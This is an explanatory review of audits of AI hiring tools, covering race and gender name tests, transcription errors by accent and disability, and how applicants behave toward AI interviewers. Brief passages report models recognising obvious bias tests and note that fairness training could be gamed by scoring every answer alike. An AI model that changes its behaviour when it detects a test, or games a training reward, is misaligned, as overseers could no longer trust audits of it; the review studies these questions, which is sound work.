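Gaebler and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 rate the real applications and calculated adverse impact ratios, which varied with the cutoff. If the district had advanced only candidates rated 5, women would have done better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants better than white ones. If it had advanced everyone rated 4 or higher, white applicants would have had the advantage, and with a cutoff of 3 the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and they couldn't show whether a gap came from bias or from real differences between the applicants.

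To separate the two, Gaebler and colleagues wrote eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns throughout, including in the transcript, where teachers often quote students or colleagues addressing them. They also removed mentions of a husband, wife or children, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. The rest of the application stayed the same. When they asked the models to name the race and gender of the invented applicants, most answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

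The test covered eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, all now superseded. The models rated female versions moderately higher than male ones. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than white ones, with smaller gaps in Mistral's models.

The gaps stayed about the same size each time Gaebler and colleagues changed the setup, although they tried these variations only on GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt four ways, dropped the summary, left out the transcripts, and told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. They also swapped in the name of a mostly white district in West Virginia, because they suspected that the model might be matching teachers to the original district's diverse students.

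Gaebler and colleagues then removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the real applications, and the adverse impact ratios barely changed. Names may have contributed little to the group differences in this pool, which would then have come mainly from the content of the résumés and answers. Alternatively, the language model may have inferred race and gender from the remaining text. The researchers couldn't rule this out, because a simple statistical model could still predict both quite accurately from the redacted applications.

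After a model has learned from raw text, developers train it further, partly to stop it from producing offensive or discriminatory output. In the journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues hypothesise that this later training overcorrected.

### Fourteen models and a reversal

If later training changes how models react to names, newer models should behave differently from older ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested this by copying Kline and colleagues' experiment on large US employers as closely as possible. They took 6,006 real ads for entry-level jobs and built four pairs of candidate profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each of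 14 models acted as a hiring manager, saw one profile at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen.

Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers affect the callback gap. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap in favor of white names was therefore:

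(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, white names should have been favoured in about 698 of the 1,396 split pairs, with a standard deviation of 19. They were favoured in 255 more than that, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The gap is almost identical to the 2.1 percentage points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. But GPT-3.5 advanced 91% of applicants, while the employers contacted only about a quarter, so GPT-3.5's adverse impact ratio was closer to parity, at about 0.98 compared with 0.92 for the employers.

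Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. Results by gender were similar. GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with gender data favored women and the other two showed no significant gap. The table shows eight of the models. Positive numbers favor white or male names, and an asterisk marks a gap that chance could explain.

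| Model | Released | Share advanced in the race test | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
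| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Most of these gaps are small, but Claude 3 Haiku advanced about 28% of the women and 22% of the men. That is an adverse impact ratio of 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule. An employer who used that model would have been open to discrimination claims from male applicants.

Gao and colleagues call the change a reversal across model generations. They think models first absorbed a preference for white names from human writing, later training pushed them past neutral, and better training has since brought some of them back towards neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account, moving from +2.12 in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and about zero in 2026.

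The results for later models are solid and show that a preference for white names is not typical of them. The evidence for a reversal is weaker, because the claim that the previous generation preferred white names rests on GPT-3.5, the only one of the 14 models from 2023, and other audits of GPT-3.5 found something different. Release date also can't fully explain the differences between models. Meta released both Llama models in the table within a few months of each other, and the smaller one favored Black names by 3 points while the larger one showed almost no gap.

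### Five newer models

The most skeptical audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), followed up an earlier study of charitable aid. In that study, models favored minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalized some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to two open-weight models (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three proprietary ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

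In each field, they combined 12 invented profiles with 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two genders. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked profiles in groups of four, with ties allowed. For each of the three fields and three formats, they planned four comparisons, which set Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 36 showed a significant gap.

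The yes-or-no hiring result is the easiest to compare with the human evidence. The callback gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excludes gaps larger than about half a point in either direction. The human gap is about four times that limit.

The hiring test used only 12 profiles, though. With ten names per race and five models, that gives 600 decisions for each race, so a gap of 0.2 points is about one decision. Names almost never changed the answer, which could mean that the models ignore names or that few of the profiles were borderline. Gao and colleagues tested the same 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on thousands of jobs and found that it favored Black names by 1.04 points. Both results could be right if the preference only matters in close cases.

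The ratings are also consistent with a small preference. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white ones on the five-point scale, a difference that just missed the corrected threshold for statistical significance. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran two models with reasoning switched on, the advantage in those models shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009. Products that let the model reason before it scores may therefore show an even smaller gap, but two models in one field are too few to be sure.

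Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether their test could have found a bias by planting artificial disparities in the rankings. They recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 and 0.19 of a planted 0.25, but could not reliably distinguish a planted gap of 0.10 or less from zero.

### Position and recognition

In the rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, or about 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for the largest demographic gap. The study wasn't precise enough to show that listing order matters more than any demographic trait, but it matters at least about as much.

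The direction of the position effect varies. Roy and colleagues found that résumés did better when they came second in a pair, but Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found that the nine open-weight models they tested overwhelmingly picked the first. An employer therefore can't correct for position by subtracting a fixed amount. If hiring software lists applicants alphabetically, a position effect can create a gap between ethnic groups, because some surname initials are more common in some groups than in others.

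Models can also identify bias tests. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked for its purpose. When the request had contained the same profile under four names of different races, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of open-ended answers and every multiple-choice answer. They also ranked the four candidates equally in every such case.

The equal ranks don't show that the models were hiding a preference because they had spotted the test. The models also gave equal ranks every time when the four profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, and they called 89% of those requests fairness tests too. Equal ranks are also the right answer for identical candidates. These obvious tests therefore can't show whether a model would favor a group in ordinary use, so Vohra and Ravikiran drew their ranking results from disguised tests, in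 which the candidates' qualifications varied as they would in a real pool. Without being asked, the models identified a disguised request as a fairness test only 2% of the time.

Vohra and Ravikiran made a mistake in this audit that other auditors could easily repeat. When they reworded their instructions, Black names seemed to lose up to 0.32 points because the schedule that assigned names to profiles had put Black names on weaker applications. Once they compared the names on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

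### Why the audits disagree

The differences between model generations can't explain why audits of the same model disagree. GPT-3.5 appears in four audits. In one of them, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and had five models estimate what each candidate should earn.

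| Audit | What GPT-3.5 had to produce | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | A score from 0 to 100 | Women, then white men, then Black men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | A written summary and ratings from 1 to 5 | Women and minority candidates |
| Gao and colleagues | One word, "yes" or "no" | White and male candidates |
| Keita and colleagues | An annual salary | Men |

The two studies also differ in which version of GPT-3.5 they tested, because OpenAI updated the model several times under the same name. Gaebler and colleagues used a version from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023.

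Results also depend on what auditors ask the model to do. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-mini advanced women 1.85 percentage points more often than men. In Keita and colleagues' audit, it estimated salaries $899 higher for men when it acted as an ordinary recruiter. An employer that used it for both tasks might interview slightly more women but offer them lower salaries.

The two audits didn't change exactly the same things. Keita and colleagues' male versions also used words such as "decisive" where the female versions used words such as "empathetic." In a smaller experiment with 300 résumés, they varied the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptive words. With an ordinary recruiter's instructions, the male name, title and pronouns alone raised the salary in three of four models. Where this effect was clear, it made up between a third and three fifths of the salary gap,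 and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

Forcing a model to choose between near-identical résumés can create a gap between groups. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 versions of 20 Australian résumés that differed only in details such as community work and interests, and had models compare them in pairs. When the instructions forbade ties, one group comparison produced a selection ratio of 0.39, which would be strong evidence of adverse impact in a real company. When the instructions allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of the pairs equal, and the gap disappeared.

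Chen and Xiao therefore consider the 0.39 an artifact of the test. That's a fair criticism of an audit, since a model forced to choose between equal candidates must choose on some irrelevant basis. But when an employer has one vacancy and its software has to pick one of two nearly identical candidates, a preference that appears only under forced choice still affects who gets the job.

However, Vohra and Ravikiran, who allowed ties, found no significant difference between the group gaps in ratings and those in rankings. Their result contradicts the idea that rating and ranking generally produce opposite biases, but it doesn't cover forced rankings, which they deliberately excluded.

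The hiring context also affects bias. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women more strongly when applicants came from Democratic-voting states. Kitahara and Yamaguchi's *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a job ad can trigger bias. Auditors who give the model little more than a job title, as Gao and colleagues did, may miss gaps that appear with a real employer's instructions.

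Most of the audits also use American names and jobs, but the preference for women seems to extend beyond them. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese setting. All five scored female-named candidates higher than identical male-named ones, and only Llama 3.3 70B's gap was small enough to be chance.

The choice of names can reverse an audit's result, as it did for Wilson and Caliskan. Auditors usually pick the names that signal race most strongly. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, trained a statistical model on North Carolina voter records and kept the 20 names per group that it classified most confidently. Such names make any reaction to race easier to detect, but many real applicants have names that reveal much less. Names also suggest social class and age, and an audit with only a few names per group can't separate their effects from the effect of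 race.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues found that the size and direction of measured bias varied with how they signaled a person's group. They signaled the same groups in several ways, including names from three different lists, dialect, and direct statements of race and gender. Young and Matthews report in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) that the study used 14.8 million prompts.

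Some differences between answers may be noise, so auditors need to know how often a model changes its answer to an unchanged prompt before they attribute a difference to a name. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a medical AI changed its decision in 8.7% of repeated runs of the same prompt. In their own audit of pain treatment, they compared each gap between patients with the variation between repeated runs. Across 24 model configurations, none of their 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was statistically significant after correction. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the configuration, the same reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

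### What a clean name test can miss

A model can treat many otherwise identical candidates differently even when the average gap between groups is near zero. In Gao and colleagues' data, the open-weight model GPT-oss-120b had a race gap of only 0.16 points, well within chance. It advanced 13% of the candidates overall. In 2,803 pairs of candidates who were identical except for the name, it advanced one and rejected the other. By these figures, almost half of the candidates it advanced were in such pairs.

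The rejections fell about equally on both groups, so the adverse impact ratio looks fine, but it doesn't reflect the harm to each person rejected. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treated the answers as repeatable, but that setting doesn't guarantee identical answers, and they report no repeated runs under the same name. Without those runs, we can't tell how many of the changes came from the names rather than from noise.

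AI tools often summarize résumés for recruiters. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analyzed nearly a million AI summaries of invented résumés. Changing the name left the facts largely the same but altered the evaluative language, mostly in the most extreme cases. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, its decisions were unstable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps could miss.

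A model can also weigh the same qualifications differently for different groups. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 invented freelancer profiles, with European male, European female or Arabic male names, against 16 French project descriptions. On average, the name made very little difference, but the weight the model gave to qualifications varied with the candidate's perceived gender and ethnicity. Two groups can have the same average score even if, for example, extra experience helps one more than the other.

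Résumés can reveal someone's background even without a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 versions of them, varying only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Models identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages, and gender mainly from hobbies and activities. Across 18 models, résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men tended to do best. Asking a model to explain its decision didn't reliably narrow these gaps, and sometimes widened them.

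One of Tan and colleagues' measures probably makes the gaps look larger than they would be in many companies. For each job, they counted only the résumés that tied for the highest score, so a difference of one point out of 100 could exclude a candidate. An employer that interviews the top 20 applicants would probably see smaller gaps.

In Chen and Xiao's study, models inferred an applicant's background from the text 76% of the time, even though every résumé listed English as its only language. But when the models scored the résumés for a job, the average difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. These results suggest the same caution, because a model can infer someone's ethnicity without that affecting the score. An interview transcript would contain at least as many clues, because applicants talk about their families, their volunteering and where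 they have worked.

Swapping the name in a transcript also doesn't test whether speech-recognition software makes more errors with some voices than others. In Gaebler and colleagues' audit, all eight versions of a teacher's answers came from the same transcript, so they shared any errors the software had made with that teacher's voice.

Name bias may also be the easiest kind to remove while leaving other biases in place. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that models' hireability ratings followed different patterns for names and for dialect. One possible reason it gives is that anyone can spot name bias by comparing the scores for "Lakisha" and "Emily" on the same text, and developers can then train it away. Dialect bias is harder to spot because the two texts no longer match word for word.

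## Does the AI penalise the way people speak?

A name audit changes the name and keeps the applicant's words fixed. In a spoken interview, applicants also differ in accent, dialect, fluency and phrasing. An AI interviewer can disadvantage applicants for any of these when it transcribes their speech, decides what to ask next, or scores their answers. The evidence on transcription is by far the best.

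### How often the software mishears

Researchers measure transcription accuracy with the word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a careful human one, count the wrong, missing and added words, and divide by the number of words the person said.

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that speech recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft had an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. According to *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on software for Caribbean emergency calls, the gap came from how the systems interpreted sounds, not from how they predicted likely words.

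*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports error rates for four groups of English speakers in the Pacific Northwest, including members of the Yakama, a Native American people:

| System | Caucasian American | African American | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
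| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Amazon's speech recognizer had a lower error rate for the group it served worst (13%) than Apple's had for the group it served best (14%). An employer can therefore help every group by choosing a better recognizer, though Amazon's error rate was still nearly twice as high for ChicanX speakers as for Caucasian speakers.

Newer systems have not reliably closed these gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 speech recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest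 releases.

The gap is larger than most applicants would face because it is based on the accent with the worst results, and the averages include some old systems. But some of the latest recognizers still had a gap of about 10 points on scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted speech, which is the kind used in interviews.

A newer speech recognition system can also be much worse for one accent. For English speakers from Uganda whose first language is Nkore, the error rate on one set of sentences was 65 points higher with a Meta system, built mainly to cover more languages, than with an earlier version of OpenAI's Whisper. Developers could easily miss such a change, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports took accent diversity into account. A vendor that replaces its recognizer may change which applicants' speech it transcribes incorrectly, just as replacing the scoring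 model changes who passes.

Speech recognition makes far fewer errors when it is trained on the kind of speech it has to transcribe. A large version of Whisper had an error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois, a creole with much English vocabulary. A smaller version trained on recordings of Patois had an error rate of 30%.

### What a few wrong words can cost

An error rate doesn't show which words the software got wrong. Suppose an interviewer asks an applicant about a time she fixed a mistake, and she says:

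"We charged a customer twice, so I checked the ledger, found the fault and refunded her the same day. She stayed with us. After that, my manager had me train the new hires."

The software writes:

"We charged a customer twice, so I checked the letter, found the fault and refunded her the same day. She stated with us. After that, my manager had me trained with new hires."

Four of the 33 words are wrong, an error rate of 12%. The transcript no longer shows the result the applicant described, which was that the customer stayed. It also makes it sound as if she needed training, when her manager trusted her to train others. If the software had instead dropped "so," "and," "that" and one "the," the error rate would have been the same but the answer would have kept its meaning.

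A good language model might infer that "stated" should be "stayed," but there is less to suggest an error in "had me trained with new hires," which reads as an ordinary sentence.

Amazon's error rate in the table is 7% for its best-served group and 13% for its worst-served group. If an answer depends on five key words, and the software is equally likely to get any word wrong, the chance of losing at least one of them is 30% for the best-served group and 50% for the worst-served.

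Speakers with regional accents may also get more wrong words in their transcripts, the more harmful kind of error. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found that most errors for speakers from West Yorkshire were wrong words, often because of how the accent sounds, while most errors for speakers of standard southern British English were missing words.

Speech recognizers can also mishandle grammar. In African American English, "I be closing the store" means that the speaker regularly closes it. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reviews studies showing that recognizers tend to misread or ignore this use of "be." If the software writes "I'd been closing the store," the transcript presents a current responsibility as a past one.

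These studies measure transcription rather than hiring decisions, so they can't show how many applicants lose a place because of transcription errors. An employer could find out by correcting a sample of transcripts by hand and running the scoring model on both versions.

### Stuttering and deaf speech

In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) ran 11 open-source speech recognizers on 3,430 clips from interviews with people who stutter. They compared each transcript with what the speaker had meant to say, without the repetitions. The best system, NVIDIA's Canary, had an error rate of 13.9%, and Whisper Large v3 had 16.1%. The other nine ranged from 24% to 73%.

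Some of Canary's errors would badly damage an interview answer. It transcribed "I had therapy" as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat," and "as long as I was in the workforce" as "long-standing the workforce."

Other speech recognizers are better at keeping every repetition. This is useful to a speech therapist, but it would give a hiring model a transcript full of false starts, and the model might mark the applicant down for poor communication. For interviews, it is better to transcribe the words the speaker intended, although this requires more guessing.

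Speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers. *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance* (Zhao, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial recognizers on 850 recordings of deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing speakers. According to a legal complaint that cites the study, the systems did ten times worse with deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers and got about every other word wrong.

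Human listeners also struggle. According to *Towards more robust speech interactions for deaf and hard of hearing users*, deaf speech is often as hard for people to follow as it is for software. In *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation*, Whisper Large v3 did about as well as eight untrained listeners on recordings of people with dysarthria, a disorder that slurs speech. The study had only three patients, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a recruiter who has never met the applicant may also mishear a lot.

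Human recruiters do have one advantage, because they usually know when they have missed something and can ask the applicant to repeat it. A speech recognizer often produces a fluent but wrong sentence, and the language model that reads it may not detect the error or ask for a repeat.

Scoring only the text can also help some disabled applicants. Human interviewers give higher ratings to people who smile and make eye contact, which many autistic people find difficult, and a model given only a transcript can't score either.

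### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she had worked seasonally for the tax software company Intuit since 2019 and had earned a bonus every year. Early on, software that checked whether she was following her scripts misheard her, which gave her a low score on one measure. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat.

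In 2024, D.K. applied for promotion to seasonal manager at Intuit, which sent her a HireVue video interview with about a dozen recorded questions. She asked for a human captioner so that she could follow the questions. Intuit replied that the software had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her, and a later email advised her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening."

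The complaint alleges that HireVue's speech recognition probably mistranscribed her answers, and that its AI then scored them too low. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment from HireVue. Intuit also denied the allegations and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

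If HireVue is right, the allegation about AI scoring fails. The allegation about captions doesn't depend on AI, since an employer can exclude a deaf applicant with an ordinary recording. The feedback email doesn't show whether AI scored her, because a human reviewer could have reached the same conclusions from a bad transcript or the video.

Disability cases like this one also don't fit the four-fifths rule, because an employer may interview only one or two deaf applicants a year, too few for a meaningful selection rate. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for individuals, and it restricts selection criteria that screen out a person because of a disability. HR Dive notes, citing a law firm, that employers can be liable even when a vendor built the tool.

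The ACLU filed another complaint in October 2026, about a test called Emotify that asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions. ACLU (2026) argues that the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. Emotify isn't an interview, but an employer could use it alongside one.

### Interruptions and follow-up questions

The call-center and engineering experiments did not report how interruptions or follow-up questions varied by applicants' accent or disability, so they can't show whether the AI interrupted some applicants more than others or asked them worse questions.

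AI interviewers may penalise people who stutter. Many voice agents decide that a speaker has finished after a set length of silence, but some people who stutter have blocks, in which they try to speak and no sound comes out. If the agent replies after 0.8 seconds of silence and a block lasts two seconds, it will start its next question in the middle of the answer. The transcript will then show a short, incomplete answer followed by a change of subject.

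Transcription errors can also affect the follow-up questions. In the invented answer above, a good interviewer would ask how the applicant trained the new hires. An AI interviewer that reads "had me trained with new hires" might ask what she learned in the training, and she would use her next answer to correct the mistake or describe training she never received.

An auditor could test fairly cheaply whether the agent penalises the way people speak. They could use speech synthesis to give it the same scripted answers in different accents, or with added pauses, then count the interruptions and compare the follow-up questions. Suppose the agent interrupts 10% of answers in one voice and 15% in another. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 700 answers per voice, or 70 ten-answer interviews per voice, if the interruptions are independent.

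An AI interviewer that writes each question as text before speaking it can display that text exactly, which could make it easier for deaf applicants to follow than a human interviewer. D.K. had to rely on speech-recognition software, which can get words wrong.

### Indian and British transcripts

*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on scoring. The researchers recorded asynchronous interviews with 100 Indian job seekers and 100 from the UK and Ireland, who each answered five general questions on topics such as work experience and career goals. They transcribed the recordings with Whisper and replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. Technical problems reduced the sample to 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts.

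GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, both now superseded, rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling. Both models scored the Indian transcripts significantly lower on hireability, positive impression and storytelling, but only GPT-4o's scores showed a significant gap on self-promotion. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian group and 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK group.

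The gap was large. The test statistics imply that if one transcript were drawn at random from each group, the UK one would score higher on hireability about 76% of the time with GPT-4o and 80% with Gemini, counting ties as half. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gap is roughly one standard deviation, about twice the penalty that human raters gave non-standard accents in the meta-analysis by Spence and colleagues.

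But the candidates in those experiments were meant to differ only in accent, whereas Rao and colleagues compared two groups that differed in several ways. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 at one university. Half of the UK group were 30 or older, and only 64 were students. The UK participants spoke English as their first language and were recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

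Age alone could explain much of the gap between the UK and Indian transcripts. Someone with ten years of work behind them has more stories to tell about it, and answers score higher on storytelling when they describe a situation, a task, an action and a result. The gap was also widest on storytelling. After Rao and colleagues controlled for sentence length, readability, vocabulary and the use of hedging or assertive words, UK transcripts still scored 0.83 points higher on storytelling and 0.44 higher on hireability. They did not control for age or work experience. Comparing the Indian students with only the youngest UK students would have been fairer.

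Transcription errors are a smaller worry. The researchers used one of the smallest versions of Whisper, but they checked 30% of the transcripts by hand. Most of the errors they found were in names, which they had replaced anyway. Subtler errors could still have made the Indian answers look less polished.

The main limitation, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, is that no humans rated the same transcripts. If recruiters had scored the two groups equally, the models would have been adding a bias of their own. If recruiters had also scored the Indian group lower, the models might have been reproducing a human bias or detecting a real difference in the answers, and only data on job performance could distinguish the two. Using both Indian and British recruiters would also have helped, because a gap that appeared only with British raters would suggest a preference for familiar phrasing.

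Rao and colleagues also ran a name audit on 50 of the Indian transcripts. They gave each transcript eight names to signal gender, caste and region, and had GPT-4o score all 400 versions. Caste and region made no significant difference. Gender had a small effect on two of the four scores, but the effect disappeared in a follow-up test. All the names were Indian, so the audit couldn't show whether a British name would have raised a score.

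A vendor could run this name audit, truthfully report that it found no bias, and sell a product that still ranked most of the Indian group below most of the UK group.

### "I think" and "I try to"

Rao and colleagues' groups differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of phrasing. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate it by writing two answers to each of 100 interview questions, mostly for software engineers. One answer was confident, and the other hedged with phrases such as "I think" or "it seems." Seven open-weight models scored the answers from 1 to 5 in simulated ten-question interviews.

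Kharchenko and colleagues found that confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged answers 2.61. The hedged scores are therefore about 20% lower, not 25.6% lower as the paper states, though the confident scores are about 26% higher. Every model scored confident answers higher, with the smallest gap for a small DeepSeek model (about 0.4 points) and the largest for Llama 3.3 70B (1.3 points). With a cutoff of 3, the average confident answer would pass and the average hedged one would fail.

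Some of the published examples differ in content, although the two versions were supposed to match. Asked about juggling several projects, the hedged candidate tries to prioritize by urgency and impact and keeps track of deadlines. The confident one also mentions using task management tools. On problem-solving, the confident candidate applies "efficient algorithms" and the hedged one finds "efficient solutions." A careful human interviewer might also score the more specific answers higher. Some hedges also carry information: "I'm fairly comfortable using Python" is a weaker claim than "I know how to use Python." The penalty for hedging alone is therefore probably smaller than 0.67 points.

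Kharchenko and colleagues present hedging mainly as a source of gender bias, because women hedge more than men. In the study of job interviews they cite, though, women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men 20.3. The hedged answers in the published examples have roughly one hedge every 15 to 20 words, or at least 50 per 1,000. If the penalty grows in proportion to the number of hedges, the gender difference would lower women's scores by only about 0.02 points on the five-point scale. The penalty matters much more to an individual who hedges a lot, or to people from cultures where confident claims about oneself sound rude.

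Hedging may also affect scores less in real answers than in these short, written ones. In Rao and colleagues' transcripts, the share of hedging words was not significantly related to any of the four scores.

Telling the models not to penalize hedging reduced the average gap only from 0.67 to 0.60. Adding examples and asking the models to explain their reasoning reduced it to 0.52, but slightly widened the gap for two of the seven models. Further training worked better. Kharchenko and colleagues report a 66% reduction, but they could train only five of the models, and the gap for those five fell by 59%, from 0.55 to 0.23. The training rewarded models for giving both versions of an answer the same score. A model could also earn that reward by giving every answer the same score, so an employer using this method should check that the model still distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

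### Dialect

The best-known evidence that language models react to dialect is Hofmann and colleagues' *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They gave models pairs of texts, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked what kind of person would say each one. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, even though the prompts never mentioned race. The newest model tested was GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence of how large the problem is in current products.

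Later work suggests that the problem persists but varies by model. The 2026 study of text annotation suggests that a model that passes a name audit may still react to dialect. Kharchenko and colleagues removed words such as "the" and "a" from answers, as speakers of Korean and many Slavic languages often do in English. Four of the seven models scored the altered answers significantly differently. The difference was clearest in Llama 3.3 70B, which also had the largest gap for hedging. The paper reports only significance tests for this experiment, so the penalty could be large or trivial.

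Speech recognition can remove dialect before the transcript reaches the scoring model. If a recognizer replaces "I be closing the store" with standard grammar, it changes what the applicant said but also removes a feature the model might have penalized. A more accurate recognizer would preserve both the meaning and the dialect. An employer that upgrades its transcription could therefore reduce one bias and expose applicants to another, so it would need to test the scoring again.

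## Do applicants behave differently with an AI interviewer?

A scoring model can only score what applicants choose to say. An AI interviewer may change whether they start the interview, whether they finish it and how they describe themselves. If 40% of applicants in one group and 30% in another finish, the adverse impact ratio will be 0.75 even if the scorer passes the same share of finishers from each group, and an audit of only the finished interviews would not detect the disparity.

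Applicants may react to being told that an AI is involved, which often happens in the invitation, or to the conversation itself. Most experiments test only the effect of being told.

### Describing yourself to a machine

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, told people that either an AI or a person would assess them, then compared how they described themselves. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, people who expected an AI stressed their analytical traits and played down their intuitive ones. No participant had a conversation with an AI, so the difference comes from what people believed about the assessor.

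In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated how analytically and how intuitively they would approach an unspecified task. On a seven-point scale, their analytical ratings averaged 6.00 if they expected an AI and 5.59 if they expected a human. Their intuitive ratings averaged 4.20 for an AI and 4.82 for a human.

People also adjust when something is at stake. To qualify for a research pool, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. Someone with no preference would give the analytical attributes ranks that add up to 18. The median total was 18 for people who expected a human and 16 for those who expected an algorithm, equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places. The shift is small but consistent across the studies.

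Applicants seem to behave differently because they believe AI gives the most weight to analysis. When Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the difference disappeared. But many people in that group quit at the writing task, so those who stayed may not be comparable to the other participants.

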